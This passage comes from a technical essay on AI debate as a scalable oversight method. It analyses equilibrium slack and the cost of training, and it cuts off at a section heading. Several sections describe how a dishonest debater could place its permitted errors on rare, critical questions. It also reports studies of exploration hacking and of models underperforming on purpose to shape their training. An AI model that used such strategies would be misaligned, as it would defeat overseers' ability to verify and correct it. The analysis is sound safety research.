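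This procedure is online gradient descent, a method for making a series of choices when each loss becomes known only after the choice. Its average regret, meaning its average loss beyond that of the best fixed choice, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Here the truth is a fixed choice with no loss on any test, so Bob's average loss must shrink toward zero. But the procedure takes a step only when Bob's loss on some test is at least δ, so it must stop after on the order of 2^q/δ² steps. After that, no test of this kind can give him a loss of δ or more. Bob's finished strategy repeats these corrections for each new question, using Alice's strategy to compute them.

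The number of corrections does not depend on how hard the sub-claims are, so obfuscation no longer helps Alice. But finding each correction means comparing Bob's answers with the truth, which may take exponential time to compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their algorithm "cannot be run". They proved that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes exponential time as probably unavoidable here, and lists as open problems proving this or finding natural assumptions that would allow a faster construction.

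### The limit on α

The theorem's soundness half implies that Bob can limit an Alice with error rate γ to a payoff of (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η, so the payoff gap Δ is 1/ρ^(d+1). Its completeness half implies that an honest Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1), minus a loss c from bad questions. The theorem allows for some questions on which she does not know all the answers and some on which her argument is unstable, with each kind making up at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the total. Each such question could lower her payoff by up to about a point, so c is about 2ε/ρ^(d+1).

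The theorem concerns an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading. There too, Bob is within α of his best reply and Alice is within α of what honesty would earn her, so the general inequality applies and gives

γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1).

If η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), the three terms add up to less than 2ε + ε + 2ε, so Alice gets less than a 5ε fraction of the questions wrong.

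Let ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01. The theorem then guarantees an error rate below 5% if α is below 0.01/4⁶ (about 2.4 in a million) at depth 5, or below 0.01/4¹¹ (about 2.4 in a billion) at depth 10. Measuring the depth-5 slack would take roughly 170 billion debates if payoffs had a spread of about 1. The spread is much smaller when both players are honest and sure of their answers, because Alice's payoff is then always 1/ρ^(d+1), but a developer testing for slack must also try other strategies.

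A sharper proof could not relax the theorem's limit on slack by much. Suppose that at depth 5 Alice lies on every question and says "about right" in every round, while Bob knows all the answers and reports them. Alice earns 0 but would earn 1/4,096 by being honest, and Bob cannot do better. So every answer can be wrong at a slack of 1/4,096, which is only 100 times the theorem's limit.

The gap is still large compared with the 1/100,000 that random challenges would give with five levels and ten sub-claims per level. With ρ = 4, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to give a useful training signal.

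The allowance for bad questions is as strict as the limit on α. At depth 5, Alice may have an unstable argument on at most 2.4 questions in a million, whereas AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice might first have to clarify a vague question, and a mistake there could ruin everything after it. The protocol's rules partly address this problem by letting Alice say "about right" in every round when she recognises that she can't defend an answer, which loses her no more than the opening reward. If she always recognises such questions, the same bound holds when each kind of bad question makes up a share ε of the total, which is 1% here.

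### Nash equilibria

The general inequality covers α-approximate Nash equilibria, and completeness holds against every Bob, including one who does not adapt when Alice switches to honest play. The error rate therefore has the same bound.

It is less clear whether such an equilibrium exists. The proof constructs a strategy for Bob against one known strategy for Alice, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues make Bob the follower. In a Nash equilibrium, Bob's strategy must ensure that Alice would gain little by switching to any other strategy, and the theorem does not show that Bob can do this within his compute limit. Any finite game has a Nash equilibrium if the players may randomize over strategies, but Bob would then need one reply to a mixture of Alice's strategies, and the proof gives a separate reply to each.

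A developer may find the Nash condition easier to check, though, because it concerns only the two trained systems and what each could gain by changing its strategy. The Stackelberg condition requires Bob to have a nearly best reply to every possible Alice, including those that training never produces.

### How large Bob may have to be

The bound on Bob's circuit size is of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential factor arises because Bob handles all 2^q combinations of answers explicitly, and the d² factor arises because he has to divide the permitted error η among the rounds. Setting η = ε/ρ^(d+1) gives the bound a factor of ρ^(2d+2), which is the square of the factor by which the permitted slack shrinks.

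These are the figures for ρ = 4, ε = 0.01 and six sub-claims per claim, with the unknown constant in the bound set to 1:

| Depth | Honest Alice's payoff | α must be below | Bob's circuit size per bit of the question | Claims at the ends of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/64 | 1.6 in ten thousand | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 36 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 2.4 in a million | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 7,776 |
| 10 | 1/4,194,304 | 2.4 in a billion | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | about 60 million |

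At these sizes, writing out the whole tree would take far less computation, but the judge would then have to rule on thousands or millions of claims instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only for arguments with ρ much smaller than q. By this formula, a saving requires ρ² to be smaller than q and the tree to be deep enough to make up for the factor of 2^(3q). This is a problem for votes among many pieces of evidence, since a vote of 99 papers would make the factor about 10⁸⁹.

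These figures are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might need far less. AISI lists reducing the factors, or proving that they are necessary, as an open problem. Some growth with depth is unavoidable. Li and colleagues give another protocol for the same problems, one that makes honesty a dominant strategy. They also prove that reliably finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d rulings if the judge's rulings are a black box.

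### Training the players and reading the result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates in which he already plays close to his best reply. They would also keep the two players in different roles. A developer could get Bob's probabilities by sampling a language model several times or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

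They add that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. If she can't find stable arguments that she knows how to defend, her payoff will fall below a known threshold. At depth 5, suppose Alice averages 0.000232, which is 95% of 1/4,096. Soundness then limits her error rate to 5% plus 4,096 times the sum of η and Bob's slack. This calculation doesn't require a stable argument or any knowledge of Alice's slack, but Bob's payoff must be within a few millionths of what his best reply would earn, because a careless Bob also raises the payoff of a dishonest Alice. An average well above 1/4,096 would show that Bob is missing flaws in her arguments.

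Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried a schedule of this kind on language models. The models debated questions about long passages, and training updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. Neither learned reliably. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and Alice's strategy barely changed. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training can reach that equilibrium. Their trial is weak evidence for this, because the trees were shallow, the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Alice's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim she was splitting. The trial shows that learning can be hard to start, but it doesn't test the limit on α, because the players hardly changed.

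### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes that Bob can consult Alice's strategy. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post introducing the protocol, Irving explains that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should see either Alice's reasoning or the context she works from. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't defend against.

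Barnes, who helped identify the obfuscated argument problem, praises the proof in the same discussion but does not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. In her view, the hard part was always telling large honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a protocol can be safe simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She says this protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. The prime-number debate fits her objection, because an honest Alice with a fragile argument earns 0.001 and a liar earns 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that debaters may know the right answer and still have no stable way to argue for it. For mathematical proofs, the obvious case, they suggest using a program that checks proofs instead.

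For other claims, a vote among many independent pieces of evidence can turn an unstable argument into a stable one. Safety here depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Alice could present twenty findings that all come from one flawed dataset, and the vote would look very stable. AISI lists recognising independent evidence as a separate unsolved problem, and warns that human judges share many biases, so asking more judges may not reveal the error.

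## The view that a little slack can be spent on the questions that matter

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits how many questions Alice gets wrong, but not which ones. She satisfies it whether she errs on a random 5% of questions or on the 5% where a wrong answer does the most damage. In its alignment agenda (2025), UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to "strategically control the failures". On this pessimistic view, a dishonest debater plays honestly on almost every question, which keeps its average high, and uses the slack to play dishonestly on the few that matter.

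Suppose a system answers a million questions, 20,000 of them critical, and gets 5% wrong, or 50,000 in total. If the errors fall at random, about 1,000 will be on critical questions. If the system can choose which questions to get wrong, it can get all 20,000 critical questions wrong and still make 30,000 errors elsewhere. To ensure no more than 200 wrong answers on critical questions, wherever the errors fell, a developer would have to reduce the overall error rate to 0.02%.

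### The price of neglecting a rare question

The same reasoning applies to payoffs. Let S be a set of questions, and let μ(S) be its share of μ, the distribution that supplies the training questions. Suppose that in an α-approximate equilibrium a player falls short of the best reply by an average of ℓ on the questions in S. The player could switch to the best reply on S and leave the rest of the strategy alone. Only a share μ(S) of questions come from S, so the switch would raise the player's average payoff by μ(S) × ℓ. No switch can gain more than α, so

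μ(S) × ℓ ≤ α, and therefore ℓ ≤ α/μ(S).

If α = 0.001 and S contains half of the training questions, the player falls short by at most 0.002 on average across S. If S is instead a set of dangerous questions that make up 0.0001 of training, the limit is 10. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 2, and a limit of 10 rules nothing out.

The toy game from the first section shows how bad play on S can get. Suppose Alice answers honestly and Bob checks thoroughly on every question outside S, but on S Alice always lies and Bob accepts every answer. Alice can't gain by changing, because honesty is her best reply to thorough checking and lying is her best reply to acceptance. Bob would gain 1.6 on each question in S by checking it, but that is 0.00016 when averaged over all questions. Every answer to a dangerous question is wrong, yet the pair has used less than a sixth of the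 permitted slack. They could do the same on any set that makes up no more than 0.0625% of training.

Alice can tell these lies and stay within the permitted slack even if Bob catches all of them. She then loses 1 point on each question in S, or 0.0001 on average, which is a tenth of the slack. A developer who could list the questions in S would discover the problem after a few debates, but one who audited 1,000 random questions would miss S nine times out of ten.

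Limits on the error rate weaken in the same way. If Alice errs on at most a share γ of all questions, she may err on up to γ/μ(S) of those in S. To keep that share below 1% when μ(S) is 0.0001, γ must be below one in a million. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, this stricter limit would cut the permitted slack from 2.4 in a million to about 5 in a hundred billion and multiply the bound on Bob's circuit size by 2.5 billion.

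That theorem's completeness half guarantees an honest Alice her payoff on each question that meets the conditions, averaged only over the protocol's random draws. Its soundness half also averages over the questions, so the Bob in the proof can be badly wrong on a rare set of them.

### Branches that play rarely reaches

Positions inside a debate work like questions. If play reaches a position with probability p, Bob may fall short there by up to α/p, and if play never reaches it, his own equilibrium condition doesn't limit what he does there. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) notes that even an exact Nash equilibrium can prescribe irrational moves at unreached positions, in both zero-sum and other games. A player's threat may then not be credible, meaning that the player would do better not to carry it out.

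In the toy game, Alice still gains nothing by lying when Bob thoroughly checks only three in eight answers and accepts the rest. Her honesty and his partial checking form an exact equilibrium. But if she lied on every question, Bob would give up a full point per question by sticking to his plan.

The equilibrium limits how careless Bob can be by requiring that Alice can't gain more than α by heading for a branch he neglects. This protects the branches she can reach from ordinary questions. But a line of attack that works on only one question in 10,000 can raise her average payoff by at most 0.0002. With α = 0.001, the equilibrium doesn't require Bob to have any answer to that attack, so he may fail to expose a lie there.

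The economists Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) study a similar problem in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. They use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can gain 1 point by betraying a cooperating partner in the last round. If payoffs in each round count for 10% less than those in the round before, a gain of 1 point in the 67th round is worth less than 0.001 as measured from the start. Two players who plan to cooperate to the end of a 67-round game are therefore within 0.001 of optimal play, though each will pass up a whole point in the last round. Discounting makes the gain look small in their example, as rarity does in a debate. They propose measuring slack from each point in the game where a player has to move. By that standard, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium for any slack below 1.

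### What it takes to concentrate errors

The arithmetic shows what an approximate equilibrium permits. A trained debater would behave this way only if something made it fail on the questions that matter, it could recognise those questions, and training did not remove the behaviour.

A model with goals of its own might have a motive to concentrate its errors on the questions that matter, but errors can cluster there without one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five language models and found that they answered 57.4% of specialist questions wrongly, against 34.0% of general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 points in every model. If the critical questions in a deployment are mostly specialist ones, an error rate measured on an ordinary mix will understate the error rate on those questions, even if the model answers everything as well as it can. Reward can also make errors cluster when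 the model has no such goals. Once Bob has stopped checking the questions in S, each lie there earns Alice 0.6, so training reinforces lying on those questions.

Bob may have a motive too, especially since Irving recommends that both debaters be the same model or similar ones. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that exploration hacking, such as holding back a counterargument, could allow models to cause harm even when every highest-reward strategy is safe.

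*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) found a direction in a model's internal activations that affects how it handles high stakes. Pushing the activations one way made answers to low-stakes questions more cautious, and pushing them the other way made answers to high-stakes questions less hesitant. So the model has some internal representation of what is at stake, though this is far from being able to identify the questions on which a lie would do the most harm. But Alice doesn't need to identify them precisely. In the deployment example, she is allowed 50,000 errors and there are 20,000 critical questions, so she can target all of them even if she mistakes 30,000 harmless questions for critical ones.

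Survival under training is the hardest requirement to judge. Rare questions provide little training signal. If training consists of 100,000 debates and S makes up 0.0001 of the questions, only about ten debates will be about S. But a network uses the same weights for every question, so honesty learned on common questions may well carry over to rare ones unless something in the network treats the two differently.

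Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether such a difference can last once it exists. They trained language models to perform badly only when the context contained a certain marker, then used reinforcement learning to reward good performance. One model, which initially passed about 65% of coding tests without the marker and about 20% with it, kept its low scores in marked contexts throughout. In a second task, a model improved without the marker and got worse with it. Versions with weaker initial training did recover, and fine-tuning on examples of good work removed the behaviour even from the strongly trained coding model within about 100 steps. However, a developer may not have good examples for the questions that need debate.

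The researchers trained this behaviour into these models, which had only 14 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues also tested 12 frontier models that had not been trained this way but could learn about their supposed training by reading files. These models held back to influence that training in 17.9% to 23.3% of trials, depending on how much explanation the files contained. They rarely did so when a system prompt stated only that they were in training. Many models reasoned about the situation but did not act on it, and sporadic underperformance would not be enough to resist training.

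Evidence on how stakes affect models' behaviour mostly goes against the pessimistic view. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compared the behaviour of 12 models in matched scenarios and judged it appropriate 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. But of 144 combinations of model, subject area and value, 43 had a gap of more than 20 points, and in five of those the models did worse at high stakes. Appropriate handling of individuals' confidential information fell from 95.9% at low stakes to 81.0% at high stakes. In one set of scenarios, Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. These results show no general tendency to fail when more is at stake, but a good average can hide very poor behaviour in one area. The scenarios did not involve debate training, or a model trying to choose where its errors fell.

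### Making single errors harmless

One reply is to accept that errors may fall anywhere and use the system only where no single error is grave. Buhl and colleagues take this idea from an essay by Christiano (2021) on low-stakes alignment. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let w be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between one retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system, known as regret, is of order wk√T. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

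regret of order wk√T + wε′T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of order wk/√T + wε′. The first term shrinks as deployment goes on, but the second does not. The formula allows for controlled failures by counting every error as if it did the maximum harm, w, so it is useful only if w is small.

Even then, errors can cluster in time. Buhl and colleagues' safety case relies on the expected number of bad actions between resets. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run, one of them bad on average, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions in a single run. If errors fall independently, the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 19 runs and takes 20 bad actions in the twentieth has the same average, and it succeeds at sabotage once every 20 runs. Resets do not prevent this, because the agent can recognise the run that matters without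 remembering earlier ones.

A misaligned system may also be able to do harm without making errors. Tasks such as writing code or giving research advice have many correct answers, and AISI worries that a model could consistently choose the ones that leave an opening for later attacks. Debate would not reveal a flaw in any of these answers, because each one is correct.

The main drawback of this reply is that it excludes the most consequential uses. Buhl and colleagues concede that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems, under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed for later ones.

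### Training during deployment

Retraining the system on the questions it receives in deployment addresses a different weakness. If critical questions become more common after release, retraining raises μ(S) and so lowers the limit α/μ(S). A system that starts to lie on a common type of question will lose debates and receive corrections.

Even after retraining, a model can get questions that remain rare wrong with little effect on its average performance. Retraining also corrects errors only after they happen. If the developer updates the model every 1,000 decisions, the system may get up to 1,000 wrong before the first correction, and when one wrong answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, later corrections don't help. UK AISI accepts in its agenda that online training "isn't a complete solution for high-stakes contexts" because it won't produce perfect honesty. It suggests averaging over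 a large number of outputs so that nobody acts on a single response. Averaging reduces the effect of independent errors but doesn't remove an error that all the outputs share.

For high-stakes use, Buhl and colleagues also hope to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any out, and to reduce the loss further by generating many candidates. They think this might keep the error rate stable but would not fully make up for losing the low-stakes assumption. Their other hope is that human error may be less common when the consequences are more severe, which would leave mostly inconsequential errors after training. Judges may well take more care over a decision that is obviously dangerous, but a model that controls its failures would look for dangerous decisions that seem routine.

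### Giving dangerous questions more weight

A developer can also train on dangerous questions more often than they occur. If S's share of training rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, a slack of 0.001 limits the shortfall on S to 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 instead of 10. In the toy game, a Bob who accepted every answer in S would now give up 0.16 on average, 160 times the permitted slack. The other questions still make up nine tenths of training, so the guarantee for them hardly changes. This works well, with little downside, for any danger that the developer can identify in advance.

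The questions that matter are hard to identify. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to flag high-stakes inputs. The classifiers often missed cases where the stakes depended on how people were using the system. For instance, looking up a share price is routine in most settings but high-stakes when a financial company trades on the result. The classifiers also raised false alarms on very short messages such as "What's the schedule?"

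Suppose a detector finds 90% of the dangerous questions. The ones it misses make up about 0.00001 of training. With a slack of 0.001, the limit on the shortfall on those questions is above 100, so it gives them no protection. Stakes that depend on the deployment are harder for Alice to recognise too, but an agent that has worked on a project for hours may have much more information about it than a classifier looking at one exchange.

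The extra training questions also have to resemble the real ones. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk in hypothetical financial choices were inconsistent across bets of different sizes. How a model manages $1,000 in a trial may therefore be a poor guide to how it would manage someone's retirement savings. If a debater can tell practice questions from real ones, the real ones remain a separate, rare set, and the extra questions don't add weight to them.

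### Asking for a guarantee on each question

The most direct reply is to require correct answers on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues offer a debate protocol with a guarantee of this kind. This guarantee removes one source of concentrated failure, in which honest play itself does badly on a few questions and the average hides it.

It does not remove the slack left by training. Thorough checking is already dominant for Bob on every question in the toy game, yet the pair that fails on all of S has a slack of only 0.00016. A guarantee that assumes good play on each question applies to trained debaters only if they play that way, and average reward can't establish that.

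Game theory has stricter definitions of approximate equilibrium that would stop a debater from using all its slack on a few questions. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020) observes that an approximate equilibrium allows a player to take an action with a low payoff as long as she does so with small probability, and adopts a condition that excludes such actions. Mailath and colleagues measure slack at every position, and prove that in a finite game without randomised strategies this agrees with measuring it at the start, once the slack is small enough. In debate, how small it must be depends on how rare the rarest question is. With a billion equally likely questions, a debater who always lies on one of them, and loses 1 point each time, gives up only a billionth of a point on average. The average slack must be smaller than that to rule out such a debater. Checking each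 question separately would allow a larger slack, but it would require debates on all billion questions, and on every line of argument within each.

In a comment on the forum version of UK AISI's agenda, Irving suggests that learning theory might help explain the residual error. He also outlines a way for a protocol to account for badly placed errors. Suppose human judges are wrong on some unknown share of queries. The protocol would test whether an adversary could reverse the answer by choosing which queries those are, and would report uncertainty if so. This still requires the large assumption that people's errors stay within that share, and it addresses the judges' mistakes rather than the debaters' slack.

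## The view that training will stop at a local equilibrium

The limits on errors in the last two sections assume that training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could gain much even by changing strategy completely. But gradient training only estimates how the payoff would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that helps. At best, it ends where no small change helps either player, and Bob may still be a long way from the reply that would expose Alice.

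### Where gradient steps can settle

Let x stand for Alice's weights, y for Bob's, and f(x, y) for Bob's average payoff, which Alice tries to lower and Bob tries to raise. *Gradient descent-ascent*, the simplest way to train both, repeats the step

x → x − (s/r) × ∂f/∂x
y → y + s × ∂f/∂y

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x, s is the step size, and r is how many times faster Bob learns than Alice.

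A *local Nash point* is a pair of weights from which neither player can gain by a small change while the other's weights stay fixed. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this definition ignores the order of play. In many machine-learning games one player commits and the other replies, as in the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. They therefore define a *local minimax point* as one where Bob can't gain by a small change, and Alice can't gain by a small change once Bob has made his best small adjustment to it. Every local Nash point is also a local minimax point, but not vice versa.

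Their example is f = −x² + 5xy − y² at x = y = 0. If Alice moves to x = 0.1 while Bob stays at y = 0, f falls to −0.01 and she gains, so this is not a local Nash point. But if Bob replies with y = 0.1, f rises to 0.03 and she is worse off than when she started. The point is therefore a local minimax point. Whether training settles there depends on r. With very small steps, the players circle the point forever if they learn at the same speed, but they move in toward it if Bob learns even slightly faster than Alice.

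Jin and colleagues prove a general version. For any r, gradient descent-ascent can settle at any local Nash point where each player's payoff bends downward in every direction. At a fixed r, it can also settle at points that are not locally optimal for either order of play. As r goes to infinity, its stable points become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where Bob's payoff is flat in some direction.

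The solution that the debate theorems need may not be among these points. A *global minimax point* is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads. Suppose Alice chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimize f = 0.2xy − cos(y), and Bob chooses y between −2π and 2π to maximize it. Bob has two good replies, near y = π and near y = −π. At x = 0, both give him a payoff of 1. If Alice moves x in either direction, one of them gives him more, so x = 0 is her best choice when Bob can switch between them.

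Now suppose they start at this solution, with Bob at y = π. Alice's gradient is not zero there, because lowering x gains her 0.2π (about 0.63) per unit. She keeps lowering it while Bob makes small adjustments around the attack he is already using. They stop at x = −1 and y ≈ 2.94, where Bob earns 0.39. Switching to the other attack would earn him 1.65, but every small change from his current position lowers his payoff. Training has moved from the right answer to a local equilibrium where Bob's slack is about 1.26.

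### The refutation Bob never tries

Training can also stall where Bob's gradient points the right way but is too small to matter. Suppose that the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser 0, and that Alice's false answer has a refutation that persuades the judge whenever Bob gives it. Bob currently gives it in one debate in a million. This rate is plausible, since a refutation with six steps would be just as rare if Bob had a one in ten chance of taking each step. Alice wins 99.9999% of debates by lying. If she were honest, she would win 95%, because the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Her gradient therefore favours lying until Bob gives the refutation in more than 5% of debates.

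Bob would gain almost 1 by giving the refutation every time. But a language model typically sets the probability p of a choice through its log-odds y, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The gradient of p with respect to y is p(1 − p), which is about one millionth at Bob's log-odds of −13.8. With a step size of 0.1, his log-odds at first rise by one ten-millionth per step, and he needs about ten million steps to reach p = ½, even with exact gradients. After 9.9 million steps he still gives the refutation in only one debate in 10,000, so the training curve looks flat for 99% of this time.

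Real training estimates the gradient from sampled debates. In a sample of 100,000 debates, there is a 90% chance that Bob never gives the refutation, in which case the estimate contains no information about it.

Strictly speaking, this is not a local equilibrium, because Bob would gain slightly by refuting slightly more often. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) defines an approximate local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain as much as a tolerance τ by moving less than a distance δ. If τ is 0.001, Bob's log-odds would have to rise by 6.9 before he gained that much, so the pair qualifies for any δ below 6.9. Its strategic slack, which counts changes of every size, is almost 1, so the theorems place no limit on how often Alice lies.

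### How hard a local equilibrium is to find

The discussion so far has assumed that the players' training settles. Training a single network to reduce a loss is guaranteed to reach a point where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its slope changes at a rate of at most 1. Wherever the slope is at least 0.01, a gradient step lowers the loss by at least 0.01²/2, so training can take at most 20,000 such steps before the slope falls below 0.01. This guarantee doesn't extend to debate, where a step that helps Bob hurts Alice and the payoff can rise and fall indefinitely.

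Daskalakis and colleagues show that an approximate local equilibrium always exists for small enough δ, but that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. A typical PPAD problem involves a network of paths with too many points to list. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but the obvious method is to follow the path, which may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. They also prove that any algorithm that learns about the game only by querying payoffs and gradients may need exponentially many queries.

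When δ covers the whole range of strategies, an equilibrium may not exist. If f = (x − y)² and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, Alice wants to match Bob and Bob wants to differ from her, so no fixed pair of choices satisfies both. Deciding whether a game has even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is NP-hard.

Their hardness result for local equilibria did not apply to debate because it used joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. In its hard cases, x and y must stay close together, whereas in debate Alice's weights don't restrict Bob's. For more than five years, nobody knew whether the problem was still hard without joint constraints.

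In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni's *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* settled this by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when every variable ranges independently between 0 and 1. The hardness result now covers the kind of constraints that debate has. Earlier hardness proofs for other games made one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the imitated player gains by moving away from the imitator. The paper instead builds a payoff function that encodes two hard problems. At any local equilibrium, either the distances between the players' choices give a valid solution to a puzzle about logic circuits, or the choices nearly coincide somewhere and give the solution to the other problem.

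Stronger results followed within months. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of queries any algorithm using payoffs and gradients may need grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between queries. The proof does not rely on the unproven assumption that PPAD problems are hard. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) extended PPAD-hardness to simple payoffs, in which each term multiplies at most two variables and each variable appears in at most three terms.

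In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is probably hard even with one variable per player. This case is less worrying for training because the hardness concerns the number of digits of accuracy required. Their lower bound on queries grows in proportion to 1/√τ, where τ is the tolerance, so a tolerance 100 times smaller raises the bound only tenfold.

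These results all concern the worst case. The proofs use payoff functions constructed to be hard, and nobody has shown that debates between language models contain anything similar. Finding the global minimum of a loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet ordinary networks train well. But Daskalakis and colleagues describe two-player training as often unstable, oscillating or divergent, for instance in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them.

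The results rule out a general theorem that gradient training efficiently reaches a local equilibrium in every smooth zero-sum game. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium. A positive answer would have to rely on some property specific to debate. The same agenda lists as an open question whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. A developer would need to know that the model is at one to defend the safety case's first claim.

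### Debaters who chase each other

A small example shows how training can fail to settle. Alice has to put a flaw in one of two sub-claims, and Bob can challenge only one. Let x range from −1, if Alice always puts the flaw in the second sub-claim, to 1, if she always puts it in the first, and let y describe Bob's challenges in the same way. If Bob gets 1 for finding the flaw and −1 for missing it, his average payoff is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both choose between the sub-claims with equal probability and Bob finds the flaw half the time.

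With equal learning speeds and a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps are

x → x − 0.1y
y → y + 0.1x.

The new squared distance from the equilibrium is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²). The distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps, while the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. If Alice starts at 0.5 and Bob at 0, after 100 steps they are at about −0.70 and −0.42. If the developer stops training there, Bob challenges the second sub-claim in 71% of debates. Alice could cut her chance of being caught from 50% to 29% by always putting the flaw in the first sub-claim.

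If Bob updates only after Alice has moved, the spiral becomes a closed loop. Infinitely small steps also remove the outward drift, but the players keep circling.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that this happens in a wide range of games. They study players who favour the strategies that have earned the most so far, with a penalty that discourages them from committing to just one. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise over all their strategies, almost every course of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties. In other zero-sum games, play can converge only if there is a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising.

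These players' regret still shrinks in proportion to 1/t over time t, and their average strategies approach equilibrium even as their current strategies keep moving. But a developer normally deploys the current network, not the average. Training is therefore liable to cycle under a protocol in which Alice gains by hiding flaws unpredictably and Bob gains by searching unpredictably.

### Better steps and a faster Bob

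For the game with payoff xy, a modest change to the training method makes the players converge to the equilibrium. In an *extragradient* step, each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update from the original position, so Alice responds to where Bob is heading. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 0.9901 per step, so after 100 steps the distance is 61% of what it was. *Optimistic* steps achieve a similar effect with less computation by extrapolating from the last two gradients.

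Both methods reliably reach equilibrium when the payoff is *convex-concave*, meaning that Alice's problem has no false valleys whatever Bob does, and Bob's has no false peaks whatever Alice does. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that without this condition, existing convergence results assume either a start near the solution or some other special structure. The exponential lower bound on queries also applies to extragradient and optimistic steps. These steps don't help Bob find the missing refutation either, because a trial step based on a gradient of one millionth barely moves him from his current strategy.

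Another option is to train Bob faster than Alice, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for prover-estimator debate. In the xy game, suppose Bob makes his best possible reply after each of Alice's steps. He then earns |x|, so Alice's gradient leads her straight to 0, and after that she overshoots by at most one step. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, under this procedure, the squared size of Alice's suitably smoothed gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, down to a floor set by how far Bob's replies fall short of the best. Bob may keep jumping between replies, but Alice has learned to play against strong ones.

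The condition is that Bob can find a nearly best reply. He can do this when his payoff is concave in his weights, because he can then climb to the maximum from any starting point, but it may take a lot of computation. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that standard gradient methods need at least on the order of 1/τ³ gradient evaluations to reach a tolerance of τ, or 1/τ⁶ if the gradients are noisy. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore raises this minimum by a factor of a thousand, or a million with noisy gradients. When Bob's payoff isn't concave, extra steps may only bring him closer to a local maximum that isn't the best one, as in the cosine example, where they would bring him closer to y ≈ 2.94.

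### Structure that could rule out bad stopping points

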